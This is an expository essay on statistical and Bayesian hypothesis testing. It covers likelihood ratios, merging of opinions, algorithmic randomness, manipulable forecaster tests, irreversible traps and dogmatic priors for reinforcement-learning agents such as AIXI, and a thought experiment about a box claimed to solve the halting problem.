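Suppose the only rival is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of fairness by $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$, and each head multiplies them by $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can work out how much evidence an average toss gives. If the coin is fair, this is

$$D = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020 \text{ nats},$$

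where a nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. An agent that starts at even odds and wants odds of 1000 to 1 needs $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, or about 340 tosses.

That is an average, and after 340 tosses of a fair coin the odds may easily be 25 to 1 or 40,000 to 1. In about 3% of cases, the evidence still favours the biased coin. Hypotheses closer to fairness take much longer to rule out, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the bias. The agent needs about 35,000 tosses to rule out a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads.

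The agent can also limit its risk of rejecting a fair coin by mistake. A gambler could start with one unit of money and bet on each toss at even odds, as if the coin had a 0.6 chance of heads. The gambler's fortune would always equal the likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin. If the coin is fair, the expected fortune stays at one unit, and the chance that the actual fortune ever reaches 1000 units is at most 1 in 1000. An agent that rejects fairness only when the likelihood ratio reaches 1000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of rejecting a fair coin, however long it keeps tossing.

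Fairness is harder to confirm against a vaguer alternative. Suppose the alternative is that the coin has some unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 initially equally likely. If exactly half of $n$ tosses land heads, the likelihood ratio in favour of fairness is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, so reaching a ratio of 1000 takes about 1.6 million tosses. It takes so many because the alternative includes chances of heads very close to 0.5, which predict the tosses almost as well as fairness does.

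### What an endless run can settle

Once the agent's policy is fixed, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every set of infinite observation streams. This assignment is a measure. Two measures $\mu$ and $\nu$ are mutually singular if some set of streams has probability 1 under $\mu$ and probability 0 under $\nu$. The fair coin and the 0.6 coin are mutually singular because, by the law of large numbers, the share of heads tends to 0.5 with probability 1 under the first hypothesis and to 0.6 with probability 1 under the second.

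Mutual singularity is the natural replacement for refutation when hypotheses give only probabilities. If two hypotheses are mutually singular and one of them is true, then with probability 1 the likelihood ratio in its favour grows without limit. An agent that always picks the hypothesis with the higher likelihood will therefore switch only finitely many times and settle on the true one, which makes the question decidable in the limit, with exceptions of probability zero.

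A measure $\nu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\mu$, written $\nu \ll \mu$, if every event with probability 0 under $\mu$ also has probability 0 under $\nu$. If this holds in both directions, the two hypotheses assign probability 1 to the same events, and no method is certain to tell them apart. The likelihood ratio converges to a finite number above zero, so the agent's odds eventually settle. The coin that melts after one toss is a simple example.

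In some cases, the evidence can be decisive in only one direction. Suppose one hypothesis is that the coin is fair and the other is that someone chose at random between a fair coin and one with a 0.6 chance of heads. If the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, the agent will find out that the first hypothesis is false. If the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first hypothesis levels off at 2 to 1.

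For an agent that acts, whether two hypotheses are mutually singular or absolutely continuous depends on its policy. The fair coin and the 0.6 coin are mutually singular if the agent tosses forever, but absolutely continuous in both directions if it stops after ten tosses. Such a pair meets the middle form of the testability criterion if some policy makes the hypotheses mutually singular.

The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani found in 1948 exactly when this happens for independent tosses. Let the chance of heads on toss $n$ be $p_n$ under one hypothesis and $q_n$ under the other, all strictly between 0 and 1. The squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts is

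$$H_n^2 = \left(\sqrt{p_n} - \sqrt{q_n}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1-p_n} - \sqrt{1-q_n}\right)^2.$$

If these distances add up to infinity, the hypotheses are mutually singular, and if their sum is finite, each hypothesis is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. There is no intermediate case when the tosses are independent. For a fair coin and a rival whose chance of heads is $0.5 + \varepsilon_n$, the distance $H_n^2$ is about $\varepsilon_n^2$, so which case holds depends on whether the squared biases have a finite sum.

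Here are three rivals that all start with a 0.6 chance of heads on the first toss, compared with a coin that is in fact fair:

| Rival's chance of heads on toss $n$ | Average evidence for fairness | Tosses for 1000 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6$ | 0.020 nats per toss | About 340 |
| $0.5 + 0.1/\sqrt{n}$ | About $0.02 \ln n$ nats after $n$ tosses | About $10^{150}$ |
| $0.5 + 0.1/n$ | At most 0.033 nats in total | No number is enough |

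The bias in the last row fades so fast that infinitely many tosses give less evidence on average than two tosses of the steady 0.6 coin. An agent that starts at even odds will probably stay close to even odds however many tosses it sees. With the middle rival, the agent would reach the truth with probability 1, but it would need more tosses than anyone could ever make. So a hypothesis can pass the middle form of the criterion and still be untestable in practice.

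Most agents' observations depend on earlier ones. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) cites an extension of the result to binary streams with such dependence, for hypotheses that give every finite sequence positive probability. In this extension, $\nu \ll \mu$ holds exactly when, with probability 1 under $\nu$, the squared distance between the forecasts of $\mu$ and $\nu$, summed over all steps, is finite.

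### When the difference stops mattering

The fading bias looks like a problem for the testability criterion, since the agent gets some evidence about it but can never settle the matter. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that makes the problem less serious. If $\nu \ll \mu$, then with probability 1 under $\nu$,

$$\sup_A \left|\, \nu(A \mid h_n) - \mu(A \mid h_n) \,\right| \to 0.$$

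Here $h_n$ is the history after $n$ steps, and $A$ ranges over all events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future. This is called merging of opinions. Someone who believes the coin is fair and someone who believes it has bias $0.1/n$ will never resolve their dispute, but their forecasts of the whole future grow closer until the dispute makes no practical difference to prediction. It mattered at the start, when one of them would have accepted worse odds on heads than the other.

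The theorem also shows why realizability is so useful an assumption. If the true environment $\nu$ has a positive weight $w(\nu)$ in a Bayesian mixture $\xi$, then $\xi$ gives every event at least $w(\nu)$ times its true probability, so $\nu \ll \xi$ and the agent's forecasts merge with the true probabilities. The agent may still not learn which hypothesis is true, and the theorem doesn't limit how long merging can take.

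Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later studied a weaker form of merging that concerns only the next observation. If an agent's prior spreads its weight evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1, its forecast of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which tends to 0.5 if the coin is fair. The hypothesis of fairness gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.5, but the agent gives that event probability 0 however many tosses it sees. Its next-step forecasts therefore merge with the truth even though its forecasts of the infinite future do not. An agent needs a separate hypothesis of exact fairness if it is ever to believe that the coin is exactly fair, but not if it only has to predict the next few tosses.

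### Streams that let a computable agent learn

All of these guarantees can fail in cases whose total probability is zero. A fair coin could land heads forever, and an agent certain that it was fair would keep forecasting 0.5. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, consider agents whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They argue that these agents are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random streams.

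Per Martin-Löf defined the best-known kind of algorithmic randomness in 1966. His test is a program that lists, for each level $n$, possible opening stretches of the stream. Under the agent's measure, the chance that the stream begins with one of the stretches on level $n$ must be at most $2^{-n}$. A stream fails the test if it begins with a listed stretch on every level, and it is random if it fails no test. For the fair coin, one test lists only the run of $n$ heads on level $n$, and the stream of endless heads fails it. Claus-Peter Schnorr's 1971 version allows only tests whose probabilities are computable, so there are fewer tests and more streams count as random.

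The theorems behind this claim are in an earlier paper by Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*. In that paper, the agent estimates a quantity that depends on the whole stream, such as whether heads ever make up more than two thirds of the tosses after the tenth. The agent will see this if it happens, and if it never does, the agent's probability for it should fall towards 0. The paper proves that a stream is random in Schnorr's sense exactly when the agent's estimates converge to the right value for every quantity that a program can approximate from below and whose average is computable. If the average only has to be finite, the stream must meet a stricter condition, density randomness.

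On some streams that are random in Schnorr's sense, each of these convergences also has a computable rate, so the agent could in principle know how close it is to the truth. This fails for the larger class of quantities. Huttegger and colleagues describe settings in which, for every density-random stream, there is some quantity that the agent learns, but not at any computable rate. They prove this by building the halting problem into the quantity.

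A 2025 paper on weak merging links randomness to agreement between agents. A stream is Martin-Löf random relative to $\nu$ exactly when $\nu$ merges along it with every computable $\mu$ that starts out close enough to $\nu$. Merging here means that the divergences between their next-step forecasts have a finite sum. "Close enough" means that the expected logarithm of $\nu/\mu$, taken under $\nu$, stays bounded as the stream grows longer.

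This kind of randomness is always relative to the agent's own probabilities, which is why Belot, in *Bayesian Orgulity*, regards convergence theorems as an embarrassment for Bayesians. The agent has to be certain that it will converge to the truth, and Belot thinks a theory of rationality should not require such arrogance. Huttegger and his co-authors reply that the failures are at least not arbitrary, because every stream on which the agent fails breaks a statistical law that its own prior implies. I find this only partly reassuring, because an agent certain that the coin is fair has no rival hypothesis to adopt when it keeps landing heads.

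Limits on computation cause further problems. According to Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys*, a computable Bayesian can learn to extrapolate any class of binary patterns that some other computable learner can. But in general it can't become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees, and it can't always use a prior that includes everything it knows about the problem.

### A forecaster who knows nothing

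The tests above compare the hypothesis that the coin is fair with a rival hypothesis. Economists and statisticians have also asked whether a tester can judge a forecaster without comparing him with a rival. In their standard story, Bob claims to know the probabilities that govern a series of outcomes, and Alice wants to find out whether he does.

One obvious test is calibration. On the days when Bob gives rain a probability close to 0.3, it should rain about 30% of the time, and the same should hold for his other forecasts. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that someone who forecasts with the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also become calibrated, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

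Bob's trick depends on choosing his forecasts partly at random. If he followed a fixed rule, a hostile weather god could send rain whenever he put the chance of rain below 0.5 and sunshine otherwise, making his forecasts badly wrong. The god can't do this if it has to choose the weather before seeing Bob's random draw.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to any test that rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true process. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a short proof. Suppose Alice's test ends after a fixed number of days and, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, passes a forecaster who knows the true process. Let $F(\zeta, \mu)$ be the chance that Bob passes if he draws his theory from a distribution $\zeta$ and the true process is $\mu$. We can treat this as a game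 in which Bob chooses $\zeta$ to make $F$ high and nature chooses $\mu$ to make it low.

If nature had to reveal $\mu$ first, Bob would simply announce $\mu$ and pass with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The minimax theorem implies that, in a game of this kind, moving first costs nothing if the first player may randomize:

$$\sup_\zeta \min_\mu F(\zeta, \mu) = \min_\mu \sup_\zeta F(\zeta, \mu) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

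So for any small $\delta$, there is a distribution from which Bob can draw a theory and pass with probability at least $1-\epsilon-\delta$, whatever the true process is. This includes processes that produce one particular sequence for certain, so the same bound holds for every sequence. The proof shows that such a distribution exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

A simple example is a test on a single toss of Alice's coin. If Bob gives heads a probability of at least 0.5, he passes only if the coin lands heads. Otherwise he passes only if it lands tails. A forecaster who knows the true chance passes with probability at least one half. If Bob knows nothing, he can still pass with probability one half, however Alice's coin lands, by tossing his own coin to decide whether to forecast certain heads or certain tails. The same argument applies to stricter tests, which need longer runs.

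### Tests that Bob cannot fool

Shmaya proved in 2008 that Bob can fool Alice's test even if she sees an infinite sequence of outcomes, as long as the test satisfies a mild mathematical condition and uses only those outcomes and the forecasts he made along the way. Tests that use only this information are called prequential.

Alice can do better if she makes Bob state his whole theory at the start, including his forecasts for histories that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that such a test can pass a true theory and still make every random strategy fail on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, removed this assumption and gave an explicit test.

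Their test rejects each theory on a set of sequences to which the theory gives probability 0. The set is nonetheless large in a topological sense, and in particular every finite run of outcomes can be continued into a sequence in the set. Whatever random strategy Bob uses, he is certain to fail on a similarly large set of sequences. A modified version of the test can reject him after finitely many outcomes, with only a small risk of rejecting the true theory.

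But a topologically large set can be very improbable, and Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant Bob is likely to fail. For any finite list of processes, he can ensure that he passes with a probability close to 1 if a process on the list generates the data.

The other approach is to restrict the theories Bob may propose. If Alice and Bob both know the outcomes are independent tosses of one coin, Alice can require him to make the same forecast every day and pass him only if it matches the long-run share of heads. An ignorant Bob would have to guess that share exactly. Sandroni and Shmaya extend this to exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. They find a prequential test that Bob can't fool, but it needs infinitely many outcomes. With any fixed finite number of outcomes, the minimax argument still applies, even if there are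 enough for Alice to estimate the coin's bias as accurately as she likes.

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts Bob to theories that a forecaster could learn from data and then use to make sharp predictions. Bob must name a date by which he will have learned enough to predict later frequencies, and Alice checks that prediction. An informed Bob knows when he will be ready, but an ignorant one can't safely name any date, because whatever date he picks, some permitted processes take longer to become predictable. The minimax argument fails here because the class of permitted theories is not compact, which roughly means that some sequences of theories in the class have limits outside it.

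### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

Bob succeeds because he chooses his theory at random and with Alice's test in mind. A hypothesis in an agent's prior is chosen in neither of these ways. If the agent compares the fair coin with the 0.6 coin and one of them is true, then with probability 1 the likelihood ratio will eventually favour the true one. The results about Bob don't change this, because they concern tests that must pass the true theory, whatever it is, and the agent only has to tell two hypotheses apart.

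The results matter more when an agent wants to check whether its whole prior is good. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails forever. An agent that always forecasts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the tosses land heads. But the hypothesis that the coin alternates gains a factor of 2 over the hypothesis that it is fair with every toss, and is ahead by 1024 to 1 after ten. An agent without the alternating hypothesis could pass its calibration test forever and never notice the pattern.

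A hypothesis can also be about a forecaster, for instance that an adviser knows the true probabilities. An agent that only checks the adviser's forecasts against a finite series of outcomes can't rule out that the adviser is ignorant and chose forecasts that would pass the check. If a second adviser knows the true probabilities, the agent can compare the likelihoods the two advisers gave to the outcomes. The ratio of the informed adviser's likelihood to the ignorant one's will grow without limit unless their forecasts become close enough.

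Sandroni and Shmaya point out that passing a test is different from learning to predict. For exchangeable processes, an agent that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias learns to forecast the next toss as well as an expert, yet their infinite test can still reveal that it was not an expert at the start. When any process is possible, no agent can learn to forecast every process, but an ignorant forecaster can pass any single prequential test that reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true process.

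## A lever that can be pulled only once: hypotheses too costly to test

An agent needs hundreds of tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, but it loses nothing by making them. It could test other hypotheses with a single observation, but may reasonably refuse because of what it would lose in making it.

Suppose an agent stands next to a lever that it can pull only once. If the lever is safe, pulling it brings a reward of 1 at every later step, forever. If it is a trap, every later reward is 0, whatever the agent does. Leaving the lever alone brings 0.6 a step. If the agent gives the trap probability $p$, its expected reward per step from pulling is

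$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 0 = 1-p,$$

so it pulls only if $p$ is below 0.4. At $p = 0.5$ it leaves the lever alone. Both hypotheses predict the same 0.6 for an agent that does so, which keeps the likelihood ratio at 1, and at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same odds. It never pulls the lever and never learns whether the lever was safe.

The agent doesn't pull the lever because it can't undo the pull. If it could push the lever back after one step, and each reward counted 0.99 times as much as the one before, it would lose at most one step's reward by pulling. It would then try the lever even if it gave the trap a probability of 98%.

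### Which interactions count as possible

The agent never tests the trap hypothesis, but the hypothesis affects its choice at every step. If its designers delete the hypothesis because it is untested, the safe hypothesis gets all the weight, the expected reward from pulling rises from 0.5 to 1, and the agent pulls. If the lever is a trap, the agent then loses 0.6 a step forever. Deleting the safe hypothesis instead is also a mistake, but a less visible one, because the agent would still leave the lever alone. If the reward for leaving it alone fell to 0.4, an agent with both hypotheses would pull the lever, but an agent with only the trap hypothesis would not.

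The testability criterion therefore can't count only the tests that an agent will make. Such a rule would also be inconsistent here. An agent with the trap hypothesis in its prior never pulls the lever, so under the rule its designers should remove the hypothesis. But the agent would then pull the lever and test the hypothesis, so they should have kept it.

A rule that counted only tests with acceptable harm would avoid this circle, but it would first remove hypotheses about disasters, since they are the most harmful to test. "Possible interaction" therefore has to mean any course of action open to the agent, however harmful. In that sense the trap hypothesis is easy to test, because pulling the lever once would show whether it is true.

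If the trap destroys the agent, the agent can still refute the trap hypothesis with certainty, because a safe lever produces an observation that a trap would not. But it can't verify the hypothesis, because if it is true, no agent is left to report the result.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can put an agent in this position for every action it might take. They choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, which gives some weight to every environment that a program can approximate from below. Then they define an environment $\nu$ that matches $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the agent's first departure onwards, $\nu$ yields a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. The dogmatic prior is the mixture

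$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The mixture of $\nu$ and $\xi$ still gives positive weight to everything in $\xi$, so it is universal too. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give its observations the same probability, so the rescaled weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, less than $\varepsilon$. As long as $\xi$ predicts an average reward above $\varepsilon$ for following $\pi$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

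In one example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of only 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

A single departure followed by a positive reward would refute $\nu$, so the testability criterion admits $\nu$ and places no limit on its weight. The dogmatic prior doesn't have to make the ordinary hypotheses very improbable, because a universal machine that generates it can run any program of the original machine with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An observer who only predicts soon overcomes this penalty because the data arrive whatever he believes, but an agent may never overcome it because its beliefs determine which data it sees.

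The first proof relied on $\xi$ being one of the environments in its own mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement by giving each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but sends the agent to hell if it ever deviates. The dogmatic prior then puts far more weight on the twin than on the original.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

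AIXI, the ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, had seemed optimal in several senses. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the given policy.

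Another claim about AIXI rested on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses AIXI's own prior, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its prior is dogmatic and the test uses a different one. Under some universal priors, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its success depends on the universal Turing machine that defines its prior.

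They note two exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward does learn to predict sequences, because punishment in the distant future can't deter it. If the agent can recover from every mistake and becomes more and more farsighted, its policy approaches the best one.

A Bayesian agent can also stop testing a hypothesis even when no action is irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, except that with prior probability one half it always gives 0. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the first step, trying the second action is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the second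 action will always give 0 has risen to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops trying the second action, despite about a 1% chance that it would eventually give twice the reward of the first forever.

### False beliefs about moves that nobody makes

The same pattern appears in game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is the best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, and the players can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts them. A Nash equilibrium also requires players to know what would happen if one of them alone changed strategy.

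Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe two countries that attract a foreign investor by granting it monopolies. In one period out of ten, one of the countries refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other. An agency that sets policy for both countries finds in the records that a country's welfare averages 3.3 with monopolies and 0 without. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both and welfare would be 4. The agency never tries this because its data suggest that the result would be disastrous.

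Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the mistake behind Robert Lucas's critique of economic policy, in which a government adopts a bad policy because it trusts a statistical pattern that the policy will break. The policy's failure then exposes the false belief. A government that wrongly believes a good policy would fail never tries it, so that false belief can last much longer. With an irreversible action, though, too much optimism is no easier to correct than too much pessimism, because an agent that wrongly thinks the lever is safe finds out too late to use the knowledge.

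Patient players give more weight to what an experiment might teach them. Fudenberg and Levine's *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993) shows that when players are long-lived and very patient, their behaviour settles close to a Nash equilibrium. But patience doesn't remove every false belief. Their *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) starts from the code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he escaped unhurt, his accuser was put to death. The law makes sense only if the guilty drown more often than the innocent. Why didn't the authorities simply announce that lightning strikes criminals, which would have needed no witnesses or trials?

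The paper argues that patient young people would test the belief about lightning. They would commit a few crimes, notice that lightning struck them no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. The belief about the river is harder to test. An accuser could test it only by making a false accusation, and he gets the chance only after a crime. Crimes are rare because the river drowns enough criminals to deter the rest. The accuser would have to risk his life for knowledge he would seldom use, so even a patient one tells the truth and never learns that the river is just as likely to drown the innocent. In the paper's model, patient players learn what follows a single departure from normal behaviour, but they can remain wrong about what follows two, such as a crime and then a lie.

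Fudenberg and Vespa (2019), in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, tested a related prediction in the laboratory. Each player had one of two types and chose between "In" and "Out". A player who keeps one type throughout and stays out gets no evidence about what would happen if he went in, so he could keep staying out by mistake. If he draws a new type every round, he gains experience with both, and the mistake should disappear. The results supported this prediction.

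### Forcing the agent to explore

An agent can overcome a bad prior by trying actions it considers inferior. A Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If the odds are even, it has a 50% chance of pulling the lever after its first draw. Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and it lowers this threshold over time. The average gap between these agents' expected future reward and the best available tends to zero in every computable environment.

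Leike and Hutter listed a stronger guarantee, in which the gap itself tends to zero, as impossible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) has since achieved it for agents that look only a bounded distance ahead. Its agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more.

These guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. After it pulls a trapped lever, every policy earns 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent with such a guarantee either destroys itself or ends up unable to do so, which they regard as incapacity. Suppose the agent tries something only ten times, although it gets endless opportunities. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen and would give it the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. The agent can't exclude this environment,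 so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no route to near-maximal rewards forever, but the known agents of this kind behave the same way without that assumption.

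One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent with either guarantee would have to test the hypothesis by jumping.

### Assuming that there are no traps

Learning theorists usually measure an agent by its regret, which is how far its expected total reward falls below that of the best policy for its environment. A set of environments is learnable if a single policy's regret per step tends to zero in all of them. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. She gives two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the trap, and no algorithm can learn both.

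No policy can guarantee a long-run loss below 0.24 per step in the lever example. Until the agent pulls, a safe lever and a trap look the same, so any policy has the same chance $q$ of ever pulling in both cases. Its long-run loss per step is $0.4(1-q)$ if the lever is safe and $0.6q$ if it is a trap. The larger of these is smallest at $q = 0.4$, where both equal 0.24.

Learnability is therefore a much stronger demand than testability. One pull would show which of the two hypotheses is true, but a class containing both is not learnable. Most of the theory makes such classes learnable by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that somebody regularly resets the environment. An agent that kept only hypotheses satisfying the first assumption would discard the one in which the lever is a trap, and would then pull the lever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in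 *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

A less drastic condition allows traps but adds an advisor who can recognize them. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent may hand any decision to this advisor, who never enters a trap and always has more than some small probability of taking the best action. The agent can now test the lever by letting the advisor decide whether to pull it. Suppose the advisor would pull a safe lever at least one time in ten, and the agent initially gives even odds that the lever is a trap. If the agent hands over the decision 44 times and the advisor never pulls, the odds of a trap rise to about 100 to 1. If the advisor does pull, the lever is safe and the agent gets the reward. As the agent becomes more farsighted, its average regret and the share of decisions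 it hands over both tend to zero.

This approach requires the designers to have such an advisor and the agent to start with correct assumptions about him. Kosoy's proof also covers only finitely many hypotheses and states. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states by assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Their bound on total regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in which states vary. With ten dimensions, the bound on regret per step falls only by about half over a million steps, ignoring constants. Cohen and colleagues cover all computable environments with an agent called Mentee, but they guarantee only that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Mentee may never try a safe lever if its mentor always avoids it.

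### Restricting the prior

The remaining option is to exclude priors that exaggerate dangers. Leike and Hutter suggest treating the universal machines that define their bad priors as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one based on how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the averaging process he used does not converge. Designers could require that a short program translate between the agent's machine and a reference machine, but which priors this excludes would depend on the reference machine they chose.

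Game theorists restrict players' beliefs using what the players know about each other. In a rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, each player's beliefs must fit the others' actual interests, which the players know almost exactly. An agency that knew the investor's profits could work out that the investor would stay without a monopoly, so the bad equilibrium would disappear without any experiment. This works only if the agency is right about the profits.

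For the lever, a restriction would limit the probability that the agent can assign to a trap. Any limit below 0.4 makes the agent pull, even when a reliable engineer has left a warning label. Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without some prior knowledge, and that people have this knowledge for any task they can already do. The designers need it to tell the engineer's warning from the threat in a dogmatic prior, because an agent that heeds either one will never see evidence against it.

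## A sealed box said to solve the halting problem

A single pull would show whether a lever is a trap, but the agent may not want to take the risk. If someone sells a sealed box and claims that it solves the halting problem, the agent loses almost nothing by testing it, but it is unclear whether any number of tests could settle the claim. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, trace this problem to Martin Davis, who asked in 1958 how we could ever rule out that visitors from space will one day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function.

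Dai (2005), in *Is induction unformalizable?*, poses the question through a story. Aliens tell Earth that some laws of physics are uncomputable and that they can build halting oracles, which take one question an hour. They give away a sample and offer to sell more, as long as nobody looks inside. Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy an oracle, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sales. Its prior is a version of the Solomonoff prior, which gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it concludes that the sample has answered every question correctly by chance.

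Dai concludes that people do not reason like this AI. Given enough evidence, they would accept that something uncomputable exists, so a prior that rules this out is too narrow to capture what we mean by induction. Ben Goertzel replied that induction might still be formalizable, and that the mistake was to formalize it in terms of programs instead of grounding it in experience.

### What the AI would predict

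The AI is right about its prior, but the prior also allows explanations other than chance. Suppose the scientists ask about the first 1,000 programs on a fixed list. Coin tosses would give 1,000 correct answers with probability $2^{-1000}$. A program can do far better if it contains the number of those 1,000 programs that ever stop. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, then outputs "never stops" for the rest. The number takes only about 10 bits to write down, or about 20 bits for a million questions, and the rest of the program has a nearly fixed length.

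The Solomonoff prior contains all of these programs, so the coin-tossing hypothesis soon loses almost all of its weight. As the tests continue, the AI gives the correct answer a high probability on all but a small fraction of the questions. But it never accepts that the box will be right about every program, because the probability it gives to the box answering the whole list correctly falls towards zero as the list gets longer. Dai's story is therefore a good objection to the AI's beliefs about the box, but a much weaker objection to its predictions.

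*Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* contains a harder version of the story, in which the aliens sell a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits. They claim these are the first digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a universal machine stops when its input bits are coin tosses. People verify a few digits immediately and a few more over the next generations. Omega's digits have no computable pattern, so the argument is that Solomonoff induction will always give the next digit on the sheet a 50% chance of being correct. This is true if the agent has seen only the verified digits, but an agent that has also read the sheet can use the short hypothesis that every verified digit will match the sheet. Each match doubles the odds of this hypothesis against coin tossing.

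It is also odd for an AI that uses the Solomonoff prior to deny that halting oracles can exist, because an AI that knew the prior's exact values would be one. For any program, we can write a second program that adds a known amount to one of the prior's values if the first program stops, and nothing otherwise. Given the exact value, the AI could run programs and add up their contributions until the total was short of that value by less than the known amount. If the first program hadn't stopped by then, it never would.

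### Ever wider priors

Building the prior from programs that may consult a halting oracle would give the alien box a positive probability. But the proof that no program solves the halting problem also works for programs with an oracle, so none of them can decide which programs of their own kind halt. The new prior therefore gives probability zero to a box that can decide this. Dai points out that the same problem recurs with every move to a stronger machine.

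He had earlier proposed skipping all of these steps by measuring simplicity in the language of set theory. A description counts even if no machine could produce the object from it. If the language has $n$ symbols, each description of length $l$ adds $n^{-l}$ to the object's weight. This covers halting oracles and much stronger devices, but it excludes a device that correctly reports whether any given statement of set theory is true.

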